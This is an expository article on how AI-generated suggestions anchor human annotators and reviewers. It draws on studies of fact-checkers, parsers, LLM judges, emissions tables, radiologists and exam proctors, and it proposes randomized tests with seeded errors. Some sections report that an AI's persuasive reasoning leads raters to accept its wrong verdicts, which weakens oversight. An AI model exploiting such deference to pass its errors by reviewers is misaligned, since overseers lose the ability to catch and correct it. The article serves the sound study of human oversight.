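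The team needs to measure agreement before it cleans the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with more than 6,400 annotators, collected three to five judgements for each item and kept the three that agreed most. This removes careless answers, but it also exaggerates agreement. If there were only two options, five people answering at random would always include three who agreed. The effect is weaker with the dataset's six levels of preference, but readers still can't tell from the retained judgements how much the original annotators disagreed.

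The ceiling also reflects only what annotators prefer, which may not be what is best. If most of them favour longer answers, a reward model that only counts words could come close to the ceiling. Nie and colleagues reduce this risk by filtering generated pairs on differences in length and emoji count.

### When AI help makes raters miss errors

An AI assistant might help raters judge answers that are hard to check, but it could also lead them to repeat its mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

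*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by another Google DeepMind team, tested this on fact-checking, where trained raters could establish the right answers. The team used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed.

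The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using these same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

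They then tested which kind of help worked best on the sentences the AI was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table compares three groups on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
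| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. Jain and colleagues report that the drop was statistically significant. They found the same problem when raters saw the verdict with a confidence score, with or without the evidence and reasoning. Showing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not significantly. Neither search results alone nor a debate format with arguments for both verdicts made a clear difference. Only the quoted evidence raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong.

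The same figures show that a correction rate can fall even when the AI has not improved. Raters without help disagreed with the AI's verdict on about 42% of sentences. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict disagreed on only 26%, though the sentences and verdicts were the same. The raters' error rate barely changed, from 33% to 30%, because they accepted more of the AI's right verdicts but also more of its wrong ones.

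Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

The AI's help became less useful as raters gained experience. By a later round, their unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and accuracy fell to 70.0% when raters saw the AI's full output and its confidence. A developer who tests an assistant only once may not notice if it later starts to make the labels worse.

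*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the earlier study's first author as senior researcher, looked at tasks closer to AI safety, such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. It collected judgements on 3,957 questions and took the most common of three raters' answers to each. One assistant offered raters up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. The other divided the question into parts and answered those it was confident about.

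| Kind of help | Accuracy overall, without and with help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers with reasons | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Question in parts, some filled in | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on questions the AI got wrong, raters with AI assistance were correct about 40% less often than those without it. Shi and colleagues call this an observational comparison, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The researchers could detect this drop only because they knew the right answers, just as planting known bugs in code shows how many errors a reviewer misses.

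Withholding the AI's confidence and shuffling its suggestions did not prevent the drop. On a set of questions about lying, raters who picked from the list chose the right suggestion only 11% of the time when the AI's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was right. The other assistant was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts itself, leaving raters mostly to review its answers.

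## Anchoring: labelling from scratch compared with correcting a suggestion

Unlike the Google DeepMind researchers, most labelling teams don't know the right answers in advance. They can still measure how much suggestions change the labels by having people label the same items with and without suggestions.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The wheel's number had no bearing on the answer, so any pull towards it was a mistake. An AI's suggestion, however, is often right, so a reviewer who leans on it may produce better labels than one who works alone. Anchoring does harm when the suggestion is wrong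 and the reviewer would have labelled the item correctly without it.

### The case for correcting

Much of the case for correcting a program's labels instead of labelling from scratch comes from an experiment for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of American English text with grammatical labels. In *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English*, Marcus, Santorini and Magerman (1990) asked four annotators with graduate training in linguistics to mark the part of speech of every word. Each annotator labelled four texts from scratch, then corrected a program's labels on four others from the same genres.

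| | From scratch | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a text of 2,000 words | 80 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Words on which two annotators disagreed | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Words that differed from the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting suggested labels was faster, more consistent and more accurate than labelling from scratch. But the program's labels differed from the benchmark on 7.8% of words in those texts, and 4.0% differed after the annotators corrected them. If the annotators introduced no new errors, they caught only about half of the wrong labels.

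The design also favoured correcting. The annotators always labelled from scratch first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected. Their training had also included 15 hours of correcting and six of labelling from scratch. The two tasks used different texts, so some of the gap in accuracy could come from easier material.

The benchmark was a hand-corrected version of labels from an older collection, the Brown Corpus. According to *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993), the program had learned from the same collection. If it had learned a mistake there that neither the annotators nor the people who prepared the benchmark noticed, the comparison would count the mistake as correct.

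### Three corrected versions of the same sentences

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, removed most of these problems by using the same sentences throughout. They took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and recruited five students, who had trained for two months and then labelled similar sentences for five more. For each sentence, they assigned the students at random to five jobs:

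1. One student labelled the sentence from scratch.
2. Another reviewed that student's labels.
3. Another reviewed the labels from a parser called Turbo.
4. Another reviewed the labels from a parser called RBG.
5. The last judged the three finished versions wherever they differed.

Reviewers did not know whether the labels came from a person or a parser. They also had to delete a mark beside each word whose labels they accepted, so they could not approve a word by skipping it.

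This produced three reference sets for the same sentences. The table shows each parser's score on each set. A word counts as correct if the parser gave both the right head (the word it depends on) and the right relation to that head, and the score is the share of words that are correct.

| Reference set | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's labels, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
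| RBG's labels, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well on the human-based set, but each beat the other by about four points on the set made by correcting its own output. A team comparing them on either corrected set would therefore pick the parser that had supplied the suggestions. Each parser also scored higher on the other's set than on the human-based set, because the two produced many of the same labels and reviewers left those unchanged.

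These scores also show that the correction rate can understate the error rate. Turbo scored 89.2% on its own set, so reviewers changed 10.8% of its labels. Measured against the human-based set, 17.7% of its labels were wrong. If the human-based set is right, reviewers caught at most 61% of Turbo's errors and, by the same calculation, at most 68% of RBG's.

Where the human-based and Turbo-based sets differed, the judges chose the human-based label 62–64% of the time, depending on the kind of label. Against the RBG-based set, they chose it 57–61% of the time. Two people had worked on each human-based label and only one on each parser-based label, so some of this advantage may come from the extra person. That can't explain why each parser did best on its own set, since labels in both parser-based sets had one reviewer each.

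The disadvantage came mostly from labels that only one parser had proposed. When a reviewer had accepted such a label and the human-based set had a different one, judges preferred the human-based label 74–85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the accepted label, judges preferred the human-based one only 52–58% of the time, and the preference was statistically clear only for the choice of head word.

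Berzak and colleagues therefore propose showing people a suggestion only where several parsers agree, and having them label the rest from scratch. This would keep much of the time saving. But it relies on the parsers making different mistakes, and these two were trained on the same data. If both made the same mistake, the wrong label would still appear as a suggestion, with no warning that it was doubtful.

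### When suggestions do no measurable harm

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Czech newspaper text in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) and found that correcting a parser's labels did not reduce quality. Four annotators worked in two pairs of similar experience. For each text, one pair corrected the parser's labels while the other worked from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles on the next text. Nobody saw the same text twice. The people who wrote the guidelines made the reference set by comparing all four versions and settling every difference.

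Without other aids, annotators who corrected the parser's suggestions got 95.0% of words right, and those who worked from scratch got 94.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the suggestions could have lowered or raised accuracy by about a point. Across all the conditions tested, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting suggestions.

The reference set is a strength of this design. If both annotators who saw the parser's output accepted the same mistake, the two versions made from scratch would usually reveal it. A mistake would go undetected only if it appeared in all four versions.

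The parser's accuracy probably explains part of the difference from Berzak's result. The Czech parser had labelled about 91% of words correctly in an earlier test on similar text, compared with about 82% for the parsers on learners' English. If reviewers miss the same share of errors in both cases, the better parser leaves half as many mistakes. The Czech annotators also got 5.5% of words wrong when labelling from scratch, so suggestions could prevent some of their own errors while introducing some of the parser's, with little net change.

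Expertise may also help. Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006), in *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, found that automatic suggestions greatly increased speed but had little effect on accuracy. Their annotators were two of the authors, who knew the scheme of 333 labels about as well as anyone ever had, and few projects can hire reviewers with that much expertise.

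### When there is no single right answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a task with more room for interpretation than grammar, which has detailed rules that usually let experts settle a disagreement. They took 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and asked online workers which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "getting back to normal". They also used a second set of conversations from Boston, and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators in total.

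Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's choices as plain text, as text that disclosed their AI origin, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

| New York excerpts | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
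| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's suggestions were identical in every condition. If a project had counted majority rejections as corrections, its correction rate would have been 13–19%. People who never saw the suggestions, however, left out 60% of the themes GPT-4 suggested.

Using the reviewed labels as the answer key made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against labels that people made without help and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same comparison, using its own suggestions.

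Annotators were no faster with suggestions. The longer times may be due to an extra question they had to answer about the quality of the suggestions. Suggestions could also save less time on this task than in the Penn experiment, where an annotator who accepted a label could move on to the next word. Here, annotators still had to read the excerpt and answer seven questions about it.

The suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Without help, annotators found "basing decisions on data" in only four excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal reasons for deciding about vaccination. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, they found it in 19, and it tied for second most common.

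Perhaps the 19 are right and unaided annotators missed most of them. Someone searching for 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them of it or help a newcomer learn what it means. People who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people miss labels an AI can find. It describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labels short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. The labels that annotators applied in the original project were nearly always right, but annotators often found only about half of the sentences that needed a label. A language model caught some they had missed, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" These figures come from sentences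 chosen largely because the model and the annotators disagreed, so the annotators probably missed a smaller share overall.

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had no expert answer key to show whether the extra labels were improvements. Some themes may have no single correct answer, because reasonable people apply them differently. In such cases, the suggestions replace a range of human readings with the model's reading. Agreement between models doesn't show that the extra labels are correct either, because the models may interpret the themes in a similar way that most people don't. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, closer than either model's labels came to the unaided human majority.

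Researchers still build answer keys by reviewing AI labels. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, used a language model to label conversations between chemistry students and an AI tutor. Two people checked every label the model gave to 230 utterances and either confirmed or replaced it. The model then relabelled the same utterances using its final instructions. Its new labels agreed with the reviewed ones at an average kappa of 0.79 to 0.84, depending on the type of label.

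The reviewers sensibly used this method to avoid assuming that the AI was wrong whenever it disagreed with a person. But any AI mistakes they left in place count as correct answers in the score. Comparing the model with labels made from scratch on a new sample would show how much of the agreement came from the review itself.

### Why agreement is not independent evidence

Two reviewers who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, but a shared suggestion gives them a common one to make.

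Suppose two of the shop's employees label 1,000 messages from scratch. Each gets 93% right, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on about 87% of the messages, and they choose the same wrong label for only about two messages.

Now suppose that both see suggestions from a model that gets 150 of the messages wrong. Each employee misses 60% of the wrong suggestions and fixes the rest, without changing any right ones. The results are then:

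- Each employee finishes with 90 wrong labels, so accuracy falls from 93% to 91%.
- They agree on the 850 right suggestions, the 24 wrong ones that both fix, and the 54 wrong ones that both miss. Agreement therefore rises from 87% to 93%.
- The number of messages on which they agree on a wrong label rises from about two to 54.

More reviewers would not solve the problem. If a third employee missed errors at the same rate, all three would still accept the same 32 or so wrong suggestions. The actual number is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same plausible mistakes.

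The experiments fit this pattern. Agreement rose with suggestions in the Penn experiment, where accuracy improved, and in the Czech one, where accuracy hardly changed. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the greater consistency to the parser's influence on the annotators. Higher agreement therefore can't show whether suggestions made labels better or worse. A project that uses agreement as evidence of quality needs to measure it between annotators who saw no suggestion, or at least between one who did and one who didn't.

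### AI judges shown an earlier label

Using a language model instead of a person to check labels may not avoid anchoring, because the model can also be anchored by the earlier label if its instructions include it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three classes for compliance with messaging rules. An older AI classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 48 of those 222 correctly when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 25 when its instructions included that label. Because the classifier was wrong on all 222, GPT-4.1 detected an error whenever it disagreed with the classifier. It did so on 34% of these messages without the label and 18% with it.

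The researchers also took 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and planted a wrong label in the instructions for each. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without an earlier label. It switched to the planted label on 17 of those 167, or about 10%.

The instructions that included the earlier label also described the message as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. The revision note probably wasn't the cause, because it made almost no difference by itself on the 222 misclassified messages. Nobody tested the attempt number separately. But in the planted-label test, accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points while agreement with the planted label rose by 7.3. An attempt number gives a model no reason to choose one wrong label over another, so the planted label probably caused most of that shift.

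A warning to ignore the earlier information removed the average loss of accuracy in the planted-label test. The warning didn't work in a separate test where GPT-4.1 scored a text from 0 to 5. An earlier low score, with the same kind of added information, lowered the new score by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Newer models may respond differently, but a project can avoid the problem by leaving out the earlier label.

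### A randomised test for anchoring

A project can measure anchoring during ordinary work by randomly choosing what the reviewer sees for each item. Suppose the shop takes 2,000 messages. It suggests the model's first choice on 1,500, suggests the model's second choice on 100, and leaves the field blank on the other 400. The software records both choices for every message.

| What the employee sees | Final label is the model's first choice | Final label is its second choice |
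|---|---|---|
| First choice (1,500 messages) | 97% | 2% |
| Nothing (400 messages) | 89% | 6% |
| Second choice (100 messages) | 64% | 30% |

The first two rows show how much the suggestions influence employees' labels. Employees choose the model's label on 89% of messages when they don't see it and on 97% when they do, a difference of eight points with a margin of error of about three. Both sets of messages are random samples from the same batch, so a difference in the model's accuracy can't explain the gap. The gap alone doesn't show that the suggestions did harm, since they may have prevented careless mistakes.

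The altered suggestions help to separate these explanations. Employees choose the model's second choice on 6% of messages when they see no suggestion and on 30% when the screen suggests it. The difference of 24 points, with a margin of about nine, measures how much employees are swayed by a suggested label that is usually wrong. If suggesting these labels had not made employees choose them more often, the eight-point gap would probably reflect useful help.

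An altered suggestion is a seeded error, a known mistake planted to test whether reviewers catch it. Seeded errors can make reviewers look more careful than they are, because they fall mostly on easy messages, while the model's own mistakes are concentrated on difficult ones.

The shop can estimate how many of the model's real mistakes employees miss by having a colleague judge the 44 blank-field messages on which the employee and the model disagreed. The colleague sees both labels in random order, without knowing where they came from, and picks the better one, as the fifth student did in Berzak's experiment. If the colleague picks the employee's label on 33 of the 44, the model was wrong on at least 8% of messages. Employees who saw the model's suggestions changed only 3% of them, so they caught at most about a third of its mistakes, even though they rejected 70% of the altered suggestions.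 The estimate is rough because it relies on only 44 disagreements, and it leaves out any message that the employee and the model both got wrong in the same way.

For a subjective task, the colleague's preference is one more opinion, so the shop can't calculate an error rate this way. It can still measure the suggestion's pull, which doesn't require a right answer.

The details of the test matter:

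- The altered suggestions should be plausible, because an absurd label is easy to reject.
- They should also be few, since a sudden rise in obvious errors could make reviewers more alert than usual. Here they are about 6% of the suggestions shown.
- The shop has to replace the altered labels that employees accepted before it trains on the data.
- Each employee should work in all three conditions, so that differences between people don't distort the comparison.

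*AnnoABSA* (2026), which introduces a tool for labelling opinions in text, used a version of this last precaution. Eight experienced annotators each worked one session with AI suggestions and one without, on separate days, and the researchers varied which session came first. The researchers mainly measured time, but the same design can compare the final labels.

The order of aided and unaided work matters because people may learn from suggestions and carry that knowledge into unaided work. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a language model's emotion labels on 40 pieces of text and later worked without seeing its labels. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. The small drop may mean that the suggestions had little influence, or that the annotators had already learned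 how the model used each label. Starting half the texts without suggestions would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

A test like this measures anchoring for one task and one screen design. Anchoring can also depend on how much work a correction takes and on what reviewers think of AI. Beck and colleagues tested both factors using tables of emissions data.

### Showing the suggestion after a first judgement

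In another design, annotators choose a label before they see the AI's. Gao and colleagues used this design at Duolingo to reduce anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed random samples and some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed. If a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood rather than the AI's. The researchers did not compare this procedure with showing the AI's label from the start, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

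The method also produces better data than ordinary review because the software can save both the first label and the final one. Suppose the shop's employees first disagree with the model on 44 of 400 messages, then switch to its label on 20 of them. The 11% disagreement rate is not affected by anchoring to each message's own suggestion. A colleague can judge how many of the 20 switches were improvements without knowing which label came first. If 15 were, seeing the suggestions improved 15 labels and worsened at most five. The blind and open passes that Ahmadia and colleagues recommend for legal review allow a similar check.

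Reviewers label every item from scratch before they see a suggestion, so this approach loses most of the time that suggestions would save. A project without enough time to do this for every item could do it for a small random sample from each batch. If reviewers correct fewer suggestions in ordinary review, but their from-scratch labels disagree with the model's as often as before, the model probably hasn't improved, and reviewers are accepting more of its mistakes.

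## Effort, attitude and type of error: the emissions-table experiment

Reviewers may catch more or fewer errors depending on how much work it takes to reject a suggestion, what they think of AI, and the kind of error. Beck and colleagues studied all three factors with 2,784 online workers in the United States, who checked suggested figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors, so they could count the errors workers missed and the correct figures workers rejected.

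### Ten tables, eight groups

Each person saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the person marked the figure correct or incorrect. Scope 1 means emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. Rules for which figures counted appeared at the bottom of the screen. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount rather than a percentage.

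The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions to imitate mistakes that a language model had made on similar reports. Some wrong figures belonged to another year or scope, some contained a typing mistake, and some broke the rules.

The experiment varied three conditions, which made eight groups, and the researchers assigned people to the groups at random:

- After rejecting a figure, people either had to enter the right one or could simply move on.
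- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- People either received only the standard payment of £1.95 or could also win a bonus of £0.75, which went to the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. In every group, the suggestions were wrong for four of these tables and right for three. Accuracy is the share of these seven suggestions that a person judged correctly. Rejecting a wrong figure counted as correct even if the person then entered another wrong one, so accuracy doesn't measure how good the final labels would have been.

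### The cost of making a correction

People who had to enter a replacement rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). In a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and working time, they still made fewer corrections and overcorrections, but accuracy no longer differed. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports an earlier regression in which the rise in missed errors was not statistically significant either.

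The extra work therefore lowered the correction rate without making people's judgements less accurate overall. One possible reason is that people go back to the table to find a replacement, and may realise that the suggestion was right when they can't find a better figure.

The overcorrection result depends on only three tables, and one of them was unusually hard. The suggested Scope 2 figure for BlackBerry was right, but only 21% of people accepted it. Judging it required knowing about two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions, one based on the average emissions of the local electricity grid and the other on the company's own electricity contracts. Having to enter a replacement may have stopped some confused people from rejecting the figure, which would have raised their accuracy without improving their understanding of the table.

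### First impressions and bonuses

People who began with three wrong suggestions judged the remaining seven about as well as people who began with three right ones. They may have judged each figure afresh, or their existing beliefs about AI may have been too strong for three examples to change. Some may also have accepted the wrong figures without noticing the errors, and so formed no bad impression of the AI. The result doesn't rule out that trust grows over weeks of mostly good suggestions.

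The bonus made no meaningful difference. A larger bonus had also failed to protect Google DeepMind's fact-checkers from the AI's mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest that their bonus may have been too small, that people may have thought they had little chance of winning it, or that they were already doing their best. More money also won't help reviewers who miss errors because they don't understand the rule.

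### Attitude and speed

The researchers first surveyed 3,187 people about their attitudes to AI and automation. They waited a week before inviting these people to check the tables, so that the survey would be less likely to influence their work. Of those surveyed, 1,230 took part. The other 1,554 participants had not taken the survey.

People who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. In Beck's regression, those with attitude scores at or above the median had 38% higher odds of missing an error than those below it, and 11% lower odds of rejecting a correct figure.

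The sceptics were more accurate overall, but more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favours people inclined to reject suggestions. The table applies Beck's odds to a hypothetical sceptic who misses 30% of errors and rejects 35% of correct figures, rates close to those in the experiment.

| | Sceptical reviewer | Favourable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures accepted | 30% | 37% |
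| Right figures rejected | 35% | 32% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 figures if 571 are wrong, as in the experiment | 321 | 351 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 figures if 50 are wrong | 348 | 326 |

When only 50 figures are wrong, the favourable reviewer makes fewer mistakes overall, though the sceptic still misses fewer errors. If the sceptic rejected only 5% of correct figures, the two would make about the same number of mistakes (63 and 61). A project should therefore choose reviewers according to whether missed errors or wrongly rejected figures would do it more harm.

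The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those favourable to AI, which suggests that an ordinary group of online workers will tend to accept suggestions. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers, who are probably more favourable to AI than most people, may miss errors when they check AI systems.

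They call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. Beck's earlier regression doesn't clearly support that ranking, because it found larger differences in missed errors between some ethnic groups. It also found a larger difference by speed, with the odds of missing an error 1.7 to 1.9 times as high for the fastest quarter of people as for the slower quarters. The three slower quarters differed little from one another, so spending more time seems to have helped only up to a point.

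The time spent on a single table was much less informative, averaging 55 seconds whether the person's judgement was right or wrong. A project could use working time to identify reviewers who rush, but rechecking their quickest decisions would not have found the mistakes in this experiment.

### Three passes over the same errors

The type of error mattered much more than any condition the researchers varied. People caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules to catch. Because only four of the scored suggestions were wrong, each rate comes from very few tables and might be quite different for other tables.

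Other evidence also suggests that such cases are hard. *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection that the tables came from. Non-experts first checked figures that GPT-4 had extracted from 139 company reports. The 56 reports they disagreed or were unsure about then went to two pairs of experts. The pairs fully agreed on only 28, although a single difference anywhere in a report counted as disagreement.

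Unequal detection rates can make a project look closer to finished than it is. Suppose that 100 figures in a batch of 1,000 are wrong: 40 mistyped, 40 from the wrong cell, and 20 that break the rules. Three people check the whole batch in turn, each catching errors at the rates above regardless of what the others caught. They fix every error they catch and leave correct figures alone.

| Pass | Errors at the start | Errors corrected | Detection rate | Errors left | Share of those left that break the rules |
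|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 30 | 46% |
| 2 | 30 | 17 | 57% | 13 | 74% |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 44% | 7 | 90% |

The correction rate falls from 7% of the batch to 0.6%. The labels are improving, but the detection rate is falling too. Although the third reviewer is as careful as the first, the detection rate falls because the easy errors disappear faster than the hard ones.

A team that assumed a constant detection rate would underestimate the remaining errors. Corrections fell by about three quarters between the first two passes, so the team would infer that each pass catches 75% of the errors present. If the 17 corrections in the second pass were 75% of the errors present, about six would be left, but there are actually 13.

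More passes of the same kind are also an inefficient way to remove the remaining errors. After the first pass, one specialist who caught 80% of every type of error would leave six errors, while two more ordinary passes leave seven.

A team that seeds errors should therefore include each important type and report a separate detection rate for each, since seeding only mistyped figures would give a rate of 82% and seeding only rule errors would give 31%.

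### Trained reviewers

The online workers had no special training in emissions accounting. At the average speeds, the ten tables took about nine minutes, which was probably too short for fatigue to matter. Errors were also far more common than in most finished datasets. Baggage-screening experiments, by contrast, use longer sessions and rarer targets. Every group saw suggestions, so unlike Schroeder and colleagues, the researchers couldn't measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

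Experience helps, but experts also accept wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

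| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. A check based mostly on correct suggestions would have missed the large difference in how well the groups handled wrong ones.

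Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested trained reviewers, called proctors, during their ordinary work on the Duolingo English Test, an online exam. An AI model analyses each test taker's typing and raises an alert if they seem to be copying a text. Proctors then watch the recording and accept or reject the alert. The researchers attached false alerts to 170 sessions in which earlier reviews had found no cheating. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment didn't affect them.

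The proctors, who did not know about the experiment, rejected only 50% of the false alerts. In the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Ortmann Lee (2026) adds that they consistently scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks. If most of the alerts in those checks are correct, a proctor who accepted every alert could also score well, so a high score is weak evidence of how well proctors handle false alerts.

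The original guidelines let proctors accept an alert because of irregular typing, which was what the AI had flagged. The company removed that criterion and told proctors to accept an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second test with 170 different sessions, proctors rejected 71% of false alerts. The tests took place about five months apart, so the new guidelines may not explain the whole improvement.

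The average also hid differences between groups of test takers. Under the original guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of false alerts about Western test takers but 18% of those about Chinese test takers. Under the revised guidelines, the figures were 87% and 71%. Each group had only 17 to 30 people, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

Proctors also rejected more of the alerts the AI had actually raised, 13% instead of 9%. Belzak and colleagues note that these extra rejections could be missed cheating or false alarms that proctors had previously accepted. The equation for the correction rate shows that the second explanation could account for the whole rise. If proctors never rejected a true alert, and caught real false alarms as often as planted ones, the share of false alarms would be about 18% in both periods (9/50 and 13/71). The correction rate would then have risen only because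 the proctors had improved, with no change in the AI's accuracy. The figures don't prove this, since real false alarms may look more suspicious than planted ones and be harder to reject.

### Separating judging from correcting

Beck and colleagues propose that one group of people judge whether suggestions are right and another group correct the ones they reject. Rejecting a suggestion would then take no more work than accepting it. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, but its results suggest that the first group would catch somewhat more errors but also reject more correct suggestions.

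The second group must therefore be free to keep the original label. Suppose the shop's first reviewer checks 1,000 messages, of which 50 have wrong labels, and rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. The second reviewer receives 40 wrong labels and about 48 right ones. If they assumed that every rejected label needed changing, they would introduce more errors than they fixed. Mixing in some accepted messages, without showing which are which, would make them less likely to assume this and would reveal some of the errors the first reviewer missed.

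Ortmann Lee gives another reason to separate decisions. At Duolingo, proctors once answered a single yes-or-no question about whether to flag a session in which the AI had detected headphones. If the object was a hearing aid, a proctor would answer "no" to avoid penalising the test taker, and the system could record this as a detection error. Ortmann Lee considers the detection correct even though a hearing aid isn't a violation. Asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether the test taker broke the rules keeps concern about the penalty from distorting the training data.

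Splitting the work does little to fix errors that the first group doesn't recognise. If people miss 69% of rule errors because they don't understand the rules, those errors never reach the people who make the corrections. A project would need to select such items by the type of judgement they require and send them directly to specialists, because neither the first reviewer's verdict nor the time spent on the review would identify them.

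## Rare errors and tired reviewers: baggage screening

Even a reviewer who knows the rules may catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves and errors become rarer, or when a session runs too long. Much of the evidence on rarity and fatigue comes from airport baggage screening. Screeners inspect thousands of X-ray images that rarely contain a weapon, and many airports add fake weapons to some images to measure how many screeners find.

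### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures that resembled X-rayed baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found it in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of disease. Someone reviewing suggested labels is doing a similar search, in which the targets are the wrong labels.

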